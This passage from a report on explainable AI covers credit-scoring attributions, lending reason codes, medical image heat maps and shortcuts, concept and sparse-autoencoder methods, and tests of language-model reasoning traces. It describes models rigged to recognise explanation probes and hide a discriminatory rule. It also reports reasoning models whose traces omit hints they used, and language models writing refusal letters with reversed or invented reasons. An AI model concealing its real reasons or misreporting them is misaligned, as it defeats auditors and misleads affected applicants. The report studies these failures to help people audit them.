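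Sudjianto and Burakov prevent this error by switching balance, limit and percentage together as one group. They do not check whether combinations across groups are plausible. The group's contribution also does not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit, so someone has to look at the values.

An input can contribute a lot to a score without adding much information about default when it overlaps with other inputs. In one simulation, using less than 20 percent of available credit was strong evidence of low risk by itself, at 1.71 units of log odds. For people with established credit files, it added only 0.49 on average once the rest of the record was known, because late payments and credit inquiries already reflected much of the same financial stress.

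### When explanations disagree

Two attribution methods can give different reasons for the same score. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that data scientists often had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations.

A natural solution is to keep the explanation that is most faithful to the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show why this may not settle the matter. They compare three common tests:

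- **Comprehensiveness:** remove the inputs that the explanation names. The model's support for its original output should fall sharply.
- **Sufficiency:** keep only the named inputs. The support should hardly fall.
- **Infidelity:** change the inputs and compare the effect on the score with the effect the attributions predict. The difference should be small.

For any two of these tests, the researchers construct a case in which the tests rank two explanations in opposite order. To see how tests can conflict, suppose a bank subtracts 20 points from the score of anyone with high debt, a missed payment, or both, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only debt passes the sufficiency test, because debt alone triggers the penalty, but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the missed payment would still trigger the penalty without the debt.

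Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test must depend on the purpose of the explanation. When a vendor claims its explanations are faithful, a bank should ask which test it used and why that test suits explanations of credit refusals. If two explanation methods disagree about an important case, changing the disputed inputs by hand may show the reason, such as an effect that depends on two inputs together.

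### Explanations that conceal the real reason

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. Both methods send a model many artificial records and collect its outputs. Because these records often differ from real ones, the researchers could build a second model to recognize them. Their system based decisions about real people on a protected characteristic such as race but applied a harmless rule to the artificial records, so the explanation named the harmless input.

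A compliance officer can make this trick harder by testing the system as it normally runs. She might submit pairs of applications that differ only in zip code. If the decisions differ while the official explanation gives zip code no weight, she has grounds to investigate. The applications have to be complete and realistic, or the system could recognize them as tests too.

A lender could also hide a reason without rigging its model. Sudjianto and Burakov changed the leading reason for almost a third of declined applicants just by comparing them with different records, so a lender could choose whichever comparison group gives the least embarrassing answer. This is a strong argument for committing to a method in writing before using it.

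### The reasons US lenders must give

Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B puts into effect, a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant the reasons or tell them of their right to request the reasons. The same duty applies to certain unfavourable changes to existing credit.

According to the official interpretation that Shanklin and colleagues quote, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. It may also choose its own method of selecting reasons. One method in the interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and another with all applicants.

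The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 covered the use of sample forms for these notices. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

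The withdrawal didn't change the Act, the regulation or its official interpretation. A bank therefore still has to give accurate reasons when it uses a model to deny credit, but it can no longer cite these circulars as the agency's current view.

The CFPB changed Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule eliminates the "effects test", which had allowed challenges to neutral practices, such as using zip codes, that disproportionately harmed a protected group. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule guts the agency's fair-lending enforcement. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating people differently because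 of a protected characteristic.

### From contributions to reason codes

A reason code is a standard phrase that a lender puts in its refusal notice, such as "too many recent credit inquiries". A bank that follows the Wells Fargo method produces the codes in five steps:

1. It groups related inputs into factors that it can name to an applicant. Several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
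2. It chooses a reference applicant.
3. It calculates each factor's contribution to the gap between the two scores.
4. It ranks the factors that counted against the applicant and keeps the largest few.
5. It turns each remaining factor into a phrase.

Nair and colleagues illustrated the method with a very favourable reference, an applicant at the 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the approval limit is better for a refusal notice, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short of approval.

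They also show that the largest contributions may not be the most useful reasons. In their example, a short credit history and heavy card use add 4 to the log odds of default only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits this 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would remove the whole 4. If the card figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

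Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can miss factors that contributed to a refusal. If either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one has no effect, so neither would appear in the notice. A bank can run both calculations and have a person review any refusals where the results differ.

The officer should also compare the wording of the reason in the notice with the values in the file. If the group of revolving credit inputs has the largest contribution, the notice could cite a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. If he refused the loan for a reason outside the model, such as income he could not verify, the notice has to include that reason too, because he considered it.

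### Asking a model questions in plain language

Most of these checks require someone to run the model many times. TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) describe in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, lets people do this by typing questions. In one of their examples, a user asks about the predictions for patients over 30 and what would happen if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. The system answers in four steps:

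1. A small language model translates the question into operations from a fixed list. Here they are a filter (age above 30), a change (BMI plus 10) and a prediction.
2. The software carries out the operations on the data and the diabetes model.
3. It inserts the results into a prepared sentence. The share of these patients with a prediction of diabetes rises from 53.2 to 69.9 percent.
4. It keeps the context, so the user can ask a follow-up question about "these people".

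The language model only translates the question. It never writes the numbers, which come from running the diabetes model.

The software can still translate a question into the wrong operations. The best version exactly matched the correct operations for 77 percent of test questions about diabetes and 64 percent of those about credit. It matched between 24 and 51 percent when the question required a combination of operations that was not in its training data. Because the software permits only valid operations, it can misread a question and correctly answer a different one. The user can often catch this because the reply states the group and the change it used.

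Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel with 45 healthcare workers, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Of the 45, 43 had no practical experience of machine learning. Each participant answered five questions with TalkToModel and five similar ones with a conventional dashboard of charts and menus.

| | TalkToModel | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 86.2% | 74.7% |
| Correct among those answered | 91.8% | 66.1% |
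| Correct among all questions | 79% | 49% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Much of the difference came from questions about which inputs mattered most for one patient. To answer these on the dashboard, participants had to find the right tab, select the patient and rank the inputs. Across all participants, including 13 machine-learning professionals, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

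Although the gain is large, the questions were exercises with one correct answer, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. The study showed that health workers could get facts out of a model, but it did not test whether they could tell when the model was wrong.

TalkToModel also hides disagreement between explanation methods. It runs LIME with several settings and a version of SHAP, but generally shows only the explanation that scores best on its own faithfulness test. A single explanation is convenient for a nurse, but an auditor would want to see the others too.

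### When a language model writes the explanation

Newer systems use larger language models to converse with users. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* describes an interface that lets a clinician ask which facts a cardiovascular risk score uses, which patients its developers trained it on, and why a particular patient received her score. The clinician can therefore find some of the vendor's documentation in the same place as the explanation of an individual score.

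User studies give mixed results. *SimXAI* (2026) replaced TalkToModel's conversational part with a new one, and 80 percent of participants in 30 sessions preferred the new version. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared a language-model assistant with a dashboard for a heart-disease model and found no clear preference, but only five people took part.

Conversational explanations can also take longer to use. Participants in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) spent an average of 62 minutes on their tasks with a language-model assistant, compared with 34 minutes with a dashboard and 22 minutes without explanations.

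A greater risk is that the language model changes the explanation as it writes. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the three largest SHAP contributions for each of 400 unfavourable decisions in lending, employment and education, and had them write letters to the people affected. The researchers then checked whether each letter correctly stated the values, the direction of each input's effect and the order of importance.

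Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right direction for 98.6 percent of the inputs, and GPT-4o mini for 71.2 percent. Most of the errors presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal, which Van den Bulck and colleagues call "plausible falsehoods". For example, one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour in the employment model. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 letters, apparently because of an assumption that longer experience is better.

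Such mistakes can affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important input to 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men, because more women than men in the data had one to five years of experience. It also invented facts, such as telling employees with job offers from other companies that they had received few offers.

The two most accurate models showed no significant differences in faithfulness between groups, but both showed other differences. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of law school applicants, 38 percent of its letters to non-white applicants included assurances that race and gender had played no part, compared with 12 percent of its letters to white applicants. Letters with these assurances covered fewer of the other facts in the application. Withholding race removed the assurances almost entirely, but withholding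 such characteristics did not fix the smaller models' factual errors.

The loan officer can check the paragraph on his screen the way the researchers checked the letters. He needs the scoring model's list of contributions so he can check the value, direction and order of each reason in the paragraph against it. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so the bank has to decide for itself how often to do this. If the language model never received the contributions, the bank should not copy the paragraph's reasons into a refusal notice.

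## Checking what a medical image model relies on

A loan officer can check a reason such as high debt because debt is one of the scoring model's inputs and means something by itself. A model that reads chest X-rays takes brightness values as inputs. Even an image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and no single value corresponds to anything a radiologist would call a finding. The usual explanation is therefore a heat map laid over a copy of the image.

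### How heat maps work

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. One way to compute it is to take the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ for each pixel i, where f is the output and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. The derivative measures how fast the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. In a toy model with two pixels and the formula f = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the derivative is 3 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second. For a model that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray, the map is brightest where a small change in brightness would most affect the estimated age. A popular variant, Grad-CAM, does the calculation at a late stage of the network and produces smooth blobs instead of speckles.

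Another way to check what a model relies on is to cover part of the image and run the model again. Suppose a model gives a 0.80 probability of pneumonia. With a grey square over the lower left lung it gives 0.45, and with the square over the heart it gives 0.78. Each region's score is the drop in probability, which is 0.35 for the lung region and 0.02 for the heart region.

Both methods show only which part of the image the model responded to. If the map highlights the lower lung, the model may have responded to fluid, a rib, or the grain of the image in that area, and the map looks the same in each case. A radiologist who can see pneumonia there will naturally assume that the model responded to it. The problem is worse in skin images, because a mole's colour, border and pigment pattern are all in the same place.

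*Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* compared several kinds of explanation, and saliency maps got the lowest average score. One surgeon commented, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another objected that the map highlighted the most obvious anatomy and gave less weight to the areas next to it, where surgery is most dangerous.

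### Tests of heat maps

A heat map can also be wrong about location. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests:

- **Scrambled weights.** Replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. The scrambled model has learned nothing, so its map should look different.
- **Scrambled labels.** Train a new model on the same images with the diagnoses shuffled. Its map should differ from the original model's too.

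According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, some popular attribution methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that hardly depended on the model or its training data. Such a map may look convincing simply because it traces outlines in the image.

The results of these tests depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. A vendor should therefore run the tests on the kind of scan the hospital will use.

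*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) judged saliency maps in radiology by four criteria. A map should cover the abnormality, change when the model's weights are scrambled, stay similar when developers retrain the same kind of model, and stay similar across different kinds of model. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) applied four similar criteria to X-rays of the arm and hand, and no method met them all. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, a study of brain scans and chest X-rays, random maps sometimes did better than established methods on one measure.

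In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues made subtle changes to chest X-rays and ran them through a commercial prototype. The prototype's AUC fell by 8.6 percent while its heat map stayed the same. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. Experts who tried to pick out the altered images were right less than 44.8 percent of the time. A radiologist could therefore get an altered image, a worse prediction and a reassuring heat map without any sign that something was wrong.

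Heat maps can give clinicians reason to doubt a model's prediction, but they are less useful for settling those doubts. In *Pathway-Structured Privileged Distillation for Deployable Computational Pathology* (2026), a clinical expert reviewed the parts of the slides that a breast cancer model weighted most heavily. In one failed prediction, several of these were background or nearly blank, which even a non-specialist could recognize as no basis for a prognosis.

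### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built models the same way to see what those models had learned.

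The 408 COVID-19 images in the training data came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of a label, would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly.

The researchers found the shortcuts in four stages:

1. They tested the models on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Half of the predictive performance disappeared.
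2. They drew heat maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges.
3. They trained a generative model to turn images without COVID-19 into images that resembled the positive ones, and the reverse. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added and removed side markers and altered the borders.
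4. They edited real X-rays by hand. Swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative image moved the predictions in the expected direction, and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

The last stage is the most convincing because it changes one thing and uses random patches as a control. Without them, a critic could argue that any clumsy edit would disturb the model.

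Testing at another hospital, a common safeguard, would not have caught every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a model could rely on positioning and still score well at the new hospitals.

Careful data collection helps avoid shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used models that each detect one kind of cue, and found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts. The problem has continued since the pandemic. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 large pathology models for sensitivity to laboratory procedures and scanner hardware and found weaknesses in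 all of them.

### Dermatologists' audit of skin-lesion classifiers

Engineers can recognize a side marker as irrelevant without medical training, but they need a specialist to judge many other cues. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 preprint, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had two dermatologists help audit five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. The journal version appeared that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

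The audit used counterfactuals, like those for loan applications, but in the form of images:

1. **Training.** Engineers trained a generative model alongside each classifier. It learned to alter a photograph realistically and as little as possible until the classifier's verdict changed. They did this separately for ordinary photographs and for dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, so there were ten generative models.
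2. **Pairs.** From each original photograph, the generative model made one version that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant.
3. **Screening.** The researchers discarded pairs that failed to produce the intended verdicts or had visible defects.
4. **Naming.** Each dermatologist, working independently and without knowing which version was which, chose the image more likely to be melanoma, then recorded every difference in their own words.
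5. **Counting.** For each classifier, the researchers counted how often the dermatologists named each attribute. If it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one, they took it to push the classifier towards melanoma.

The dermatologists worked through thousands of images. These are some of the attributes they named:

| Attribute | Typical effect on the classifiers | Whether dermatologists use it |
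|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, with one exception | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Towards melanoma | Yes |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma in ordinary photographs | No established use |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Towards benign for some classifiers, melanoma for others | No; it probably reflects lighting or camera settings |
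| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma in ordinary photographs | No established use |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. The classifiers treated darker lesions as more malignant, except that ModelDerm treated them as more benign in dermoscopic images, a type of image it had never been trained on.

Darker surrounding skin had the most influence on a classifier whose training images showed only light skin. The audit can't show whether the classifier relies on skin tone or lighting, because the generative model may change both together. Reliance on either would be a reason for concern about patients with dark skin.

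Daneshjou, a co-author, explained in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that the classifier could learn to associate hair with melanoma if many of the confirmed melanomas in the training set happened to be on hairy skin.

To check one finding directly, the researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 real images and ran them through the classifiers again. A classifier called DeepDerm scored the pinker images as more benign, and an app called Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as expected from the dermatologists' counts. Software can't yet add or remove most of the other attributes cleanly, so the findings about those attributes rest on the generated pairs.

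The counts are also only a rough measure of importance. An attribute may score low because it is rare in the photographs, or because a change too subtle for a dermatologist to notice strongly affects the classifier. Dermatologists can also name only the patterns that people recognize. Agreement with doctors did not guarantee accuracy. Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant, but other classifiers distinguished melanoma from its lookalikes more accurately.

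### Models that name clinical concepts first

Developers can avoid some of this investigation by building medical concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first turns the image x into scores c = g(x) for named concepts, such as a spiky edge or calcium in a lung nodule. The second calculates the diagnosis y = f(c) from those scores alone. A radiologist can check each score against the scan, and if she disagrees about the spiky edge, she can change that score and have the software recalculate the diagnosis.

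Building a concept-based model can take little of a specialist's time. For *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), a consultant radiologist took about 20 minutes to list the concepts for six labels, such as "mass" and "enlarged heart". Software then searched existing X-ray reports for these phrases, ignored negative mentions, and used the results as training labels.

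Each concept needs its own accuracy figure. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* reports 89.87 percent accuracy for types of calcification. But one type was far more common than the rest, and accuracy was 44.93 percent when every type counted equally. A radiologist should give little weight to the model's answer on calcification when it names one of the rarer types.

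She should also ask who labelled the concepts. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* used labels from another AI model and warns against treating its concepts as validated clinical ones. Even with expert labels, the first stage is an ordinary opaque network that could learn to predict "consolidation" from a side marker, so the tests for shortcuts still apply.

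### Concepts from inside a trained model

Most hospitals will buy models that have no concept stage. Researchers have recently tried to extract concepts from such models with sparse autoencoders.

A large pathology model turns a small patch of tissue into a list of, for example, 1,536 numbers, each of which mixes several visual properties. A sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as a longer one in which nearly all the entries are zero. In the version that *SCALE* (2026) uses for cancer slides, the longer list has 12,288 entries:

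z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vz + d

Here x is the original list, z is the long one, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from z. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and d to keep ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ small. The first term penalizes poor rebuilding, the second penalizes the total size of the entries in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope each entry of z, called a feature, will then respond to one recognizable thing, such as a cluster of lymphocytes.

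The features come without names, so someone or something has to describe them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), an AI model writes the descriptions. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, a June 2026 preprint, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues had pathologists do it. Their system, PICASSO, found about 10,000 features in tissue from 32 types of cancer. The pathologists looked at the patches that activated each feature most strongly, but these were often too complex to show what they had in common. So a generative model also produced images of the same tissue with the feature strengthened step by step. When the number of lymphocytes grew from one image to the next, for example, the pathologists could name the feature with more confidence.

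They confirmed that the features matched recognizable tissue patterns, but they worked closely with the developers, so this is weaker evidence than the blinded naming in the skin audit. One feature responded to folds in the tissue, and engineers can switch off such features before a diagnostic model uses the data.

A recognizable feature may still play no part in the diagnosis. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, tested this for prostate cancer, which pathologists grade by the pattern of its glands. Three pathologists had outlined structures on each tissue sample, and the researchers used the outlines to name 69 of 2,048 features. They set the named features for each grade pattern to zero and ran the grading model again. This eliminated between 49 and 98 percent of the predictions of that pattern, more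 than removing any of 20 random sets of equally active features did.

The model therefore depends on the named features. But where only 49 percent of predictions disappeared, features that pathologists have no name for were enough to produce the rest.

The lists are not unique either. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points found different features, although five of their own six tissue maps stayed accurate across runs. In *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026), groups of features matched the true locations of cell types less closely (average correlations of 0.21 to 0.37) than a simple model trained on labelled examples (0.33 to 0.54).

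Other studies have tested how well clinicians recognize what these methods produce. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), four pathologists labelled images generated from the internals of pathology models. Broad tissue types were distinct, but finer categories overlapped, and the pathologists agreed less about connective tissue and muscle, which also look alike in real slides. In the reader study for *RadPRISM* (2026), radiologists rated a chest X-ray model's heat map, label and matching report text for each concept, on 100 cases from each of two test sets. Only one radiologist rated each case, so the study didn't measure agreement between radiologists.

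### Work for the clinician and for the engineer

| Method | Clinician | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Look for bright areas on labels, edges or blank background | Compute the map and run the scrambled-weights test |
| Shortcut test | Suggest cues and try them on a few edited images | Test images from other hospitals and edit thousands of images with controls |
| Generated image pairs | Name the differences without knowing the verdicts | Train the generative models and count the answers |
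| Concept bottleneck model | Choose the concepts, label examples and compare concepts with the scan | Train the model and measure each concept's accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoder | Outline structures and name features | Train the autoencoder and remove features to measure their effect |

A radiologist can test for shortcuts on a vendor's test screen. She takes 20 old X-rays with the patients' details removed and makes two copies of each, covering the side marker in one and an equally large patch of empty background in the other. If the model's scores change much more when the marker is covered, she has good grounds to complain to the vendor. If they don't, she has ruled out the marker as one possible shortcut.

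The larger audits require access to the model, which a vendor can refuse. DeGrave and colleagues wanted to include other prominent skin classifiers, but their developers declined to release the full models.

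## Checking a language model's written reasoning and an agent's log

Many language models write out their steps in ordinary language before or alongside an answer. Reading this text, called a reasoning trace, doesn't require the engineer's help that a radiologist needs to look inside an image model. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read the whole application file and recommend approval or refusal. The model might write that debt payments are 46 percent of income, that the bank's guideline is 40 percent, that nothing in the file offsets the excess, and that the bank should therefore decline. A loan officer can follow these steps without learning to read a chart and can check each one against the file.

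*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, reports that clinicians already read traces to check that a model has not skipped an essential step, such as looking for reasons to avoid a treatment, and to see which other diagnoses it considered. But a trace can be clear and medically sound without being faithful to how the model reached its conclusion, so the survey goes too far when it claims that written reasoning turns an opaque model into an explainable one.

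### How a trace can omit the real reason

A model that writes out its reasoning works in two stages. It first writes a trace r from the case x, with probability p(r | x), and then writes an answer y from both, with probability p(y | x, r). The trace can influence the answer because the model reads it before answering, but the model still has the case as input too. An applicant's zip code could therefore affect the answer directly, or it could lead the model to emphasize his debts and leave out his savings in the trace. Either way, the zip code itself might not appear in the trace.

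Developers also train these models largely by rewarding correct final answers, which does little to make the written reasoning an accurate account of how the model reached them. Many vendors hide the original reasoning trace and display a summary written by another model.

### Planted hints

To find omissions in a model's written reasoning, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. They pick out the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The hint very probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

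*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on prompts containing cues that pointed to a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue. Only one mentioned the cue, and the rest gave other reasons for the answer.

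Those models reasoned step by step only because the prompt asked them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained to reason before answering, using six kinds of hint, including an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its trace mentioned this 25 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Traces that left out a hint the model had used also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length isn't a sign of openness.

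These models are no longer current, and the percentages may not hold for newer ones. Exam questions with planted answers are also unlike most professional work, although a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis could have the same effect as a planted hint. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) describes a medical version by Moll and colleagues, who added cues such as a fake radiologist's opinion to questions about chest X-rays. Text cues changed the models' explanations more than image cues did.

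### Editing the reasoning of medical image models

Hint experiments look for influences missing from a trace, while Bhowal and Mahanta tested whether the answer depends on what the trace contains. They studied LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two small models that answer questions about medical images, and gave each model 1,000 questions from a collection of clinician-written questions about radiology images. The main results cover the questions with a fixed answer, which made up about half of the total and were nearly all yes-or-no.

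The test has three steps:

1. The model looks at the image, writes its reasoning and answers. Suppose it writes that the heart appears enlarged, and answers "yes" to the question of whether it is.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, changes exactly one clinical detail, such as "enlarged" to "normal in size", and records the answer that the new text implies. Here that is "no".
3. The researchers give the edited text back with the same image and see whether the model now gives the implied answer.

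They returned the text to the model either in the prompt, labelled as evidence, or in the place where the model's own reasoning would go, so that it had only to write the answer. The second method is the stronger test because the model continues from the text as if it had written it.

| Share of answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text labelled as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
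| Edited text in place of the model's reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |

In the stronger test, most answers depended on the written reasoning. But LLaVA-Med kept its original answer in 23.8 percent of cases and MedGemma in 38.4 percent, even though the reasoning now supported a different answer.

Several controls help to rule out other explanations:

- **Rewording.** When the researchers changed the wording but no clinical facts, between 0.5 and 3.3 percent of answers changed. The models were therefore reacting to the edited fact and not to new phrasing.
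- **No image.** Replacing the image with a grey rectangle increased the share of changed answers by 2.4 percentage points for LLaVA-Med and 12.4 for MedGemma. The image had been holding some answers in place, though not many.
- **No order to obey.** The prompt with labelled evidence told the model to rely only on that evidence. Without this instruction, MedGemma's changed answers fell by 9 points, so part of its apparent use of the reasoning was obedience. LLaVA-Med's hardly moved.
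- **Different sources.** The researchers attributed identical text to different people. LLaVA-Med changed 38.0 percent of its answers when the label was "Evidence" but only 18.4 percent when the label described the text as its own earlier finding. MedGemma followed a senior radiologist slightly more often than a medical student.

How often the answers followed an edit also depended on the type of fact edited. In the stronger test, the two models' answers followed 86.0 and 74.3 percent of edits that added or removed a finding. When the edit swapped left and right, LLaVA-Med followed only 5 of 29 and MedGemma 18 of 38. These samples are small, but a left-right error can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side. A radiologist should check the side on the image herself, even if the trace states it correctly.

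No clinician checked GPT-4o-mini's edits, and two small models tested on one dataset can't represent the products hospitals buy. Such a test also can't show what led a model to write its reasoning. Suppose a side marker leads a model to write "consolidation", and that word leads it to answer "pneumonia". Editing the word would change the answer, so the trace would pass even though the marker appears nowhere in it. Bhowal and Mahanta suggest that someone auditing a model with a high score is reading what produced the answer, but that is true only of the last step, from the words to the answer.

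A model's dependence on written text can also lead to errors. In the weaker test, the edits overturned 32.5 percent of LLaVA-Med's correct yes-or-no answers and 46.0 percent of MedGemma's. An error copied into the prompt from an old note could have the same effect.

### A changed-fact test without code

Replacing a model's reasoning with edited text takes an engineer and access to the model. A loan officer can instead edit a copy of the case on a test screen, as in the counterfactual tests for scoring models, but has to run each version more than once because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The test should never alter a live application or patient record.

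For the applicant with debt payments at 46 percent of income, the test has four steps:

1. **Unchanged case.** Copy the file and run it ten times, starting a new session each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. This shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
2. **Decisive fact.** In a second copy, lower the monthly debt payments until they take up 25 percent of income. Change them everywhere they appear, including the credit report and any calculated ratio. Run it ten times.
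3. **Irrelevant fact.** Go back to the original and change something that should not matter, such as the zip code, to another realistic value. Run it ten times.
4. **Comparison.** Count the refusals in each set, and read the traces to see whether the stated reasons changed with the facts.

Suppose the model recommends refusal in 9 of 10 runs on the unchanged case, 2 of 10 on the low-debt version, and 9 of 10 on the version with a new zip code. The recommendation then depends on debt, as stated in the trace, and this new zip code makes no visible difference. With so few runs, a drop from 9 refusals to 7 would mean little.

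Other results need more care:

| Lower debt | New zip code | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly approvals | Still refusals | Debt affects the recommendation | That debt is the only reason, or that the trace is complete |
| Still refusals | Still refusals | Lowering debt was not enough to reverse this refusal | That debt played no part; a missed payment might be enough by itself |
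| Still refusals | Mostly approvals | The zip code affects the recommendation and the trace omits it | Why it matters, or how many other applicants it affects |
| Mostly approvals | Mostly approvals | Both affect the recommendation, so the trace is incomplete | Which matters more |

If refusals continue after the debt falls, the officer can look for another reason in the trace and change both facts together. If the system gives a probability, he should record that too. A fall from 14 to 11 percent would show that debt matters, even though the applicant would still be above a 10 percent limit.

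The same method works for hints. The officer could add a line to the file saying that a branch manager expects approval. If refusals become approvals and no trace mentions the manager, the officer has reproduced the result of the planted-hint experiment on his own bank's system. A physician could add an episode of ketoacidosis to a test copy of her patient's record and see whether the software still recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor without a warning.

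### Rationales for matching patients to clinical trials

Researchers ran a larger version of the changed-fact test on software that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a September paper by researchers from Stanford, UCLA, Emory and the Mayo Clinic, sets four criteria for such decisions:

- **Grounded:** the stated reason comes from the process that produced the decision, or someone has checked it against that process.
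- **Faithful:** the explanation lists everything the software assumed where the record was silent. This is narrower than faithfulness in the usual sense.
- **Consistent:** the software applies the same policy whenever the same facts recur.
- **Actionable:** the explanation names the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

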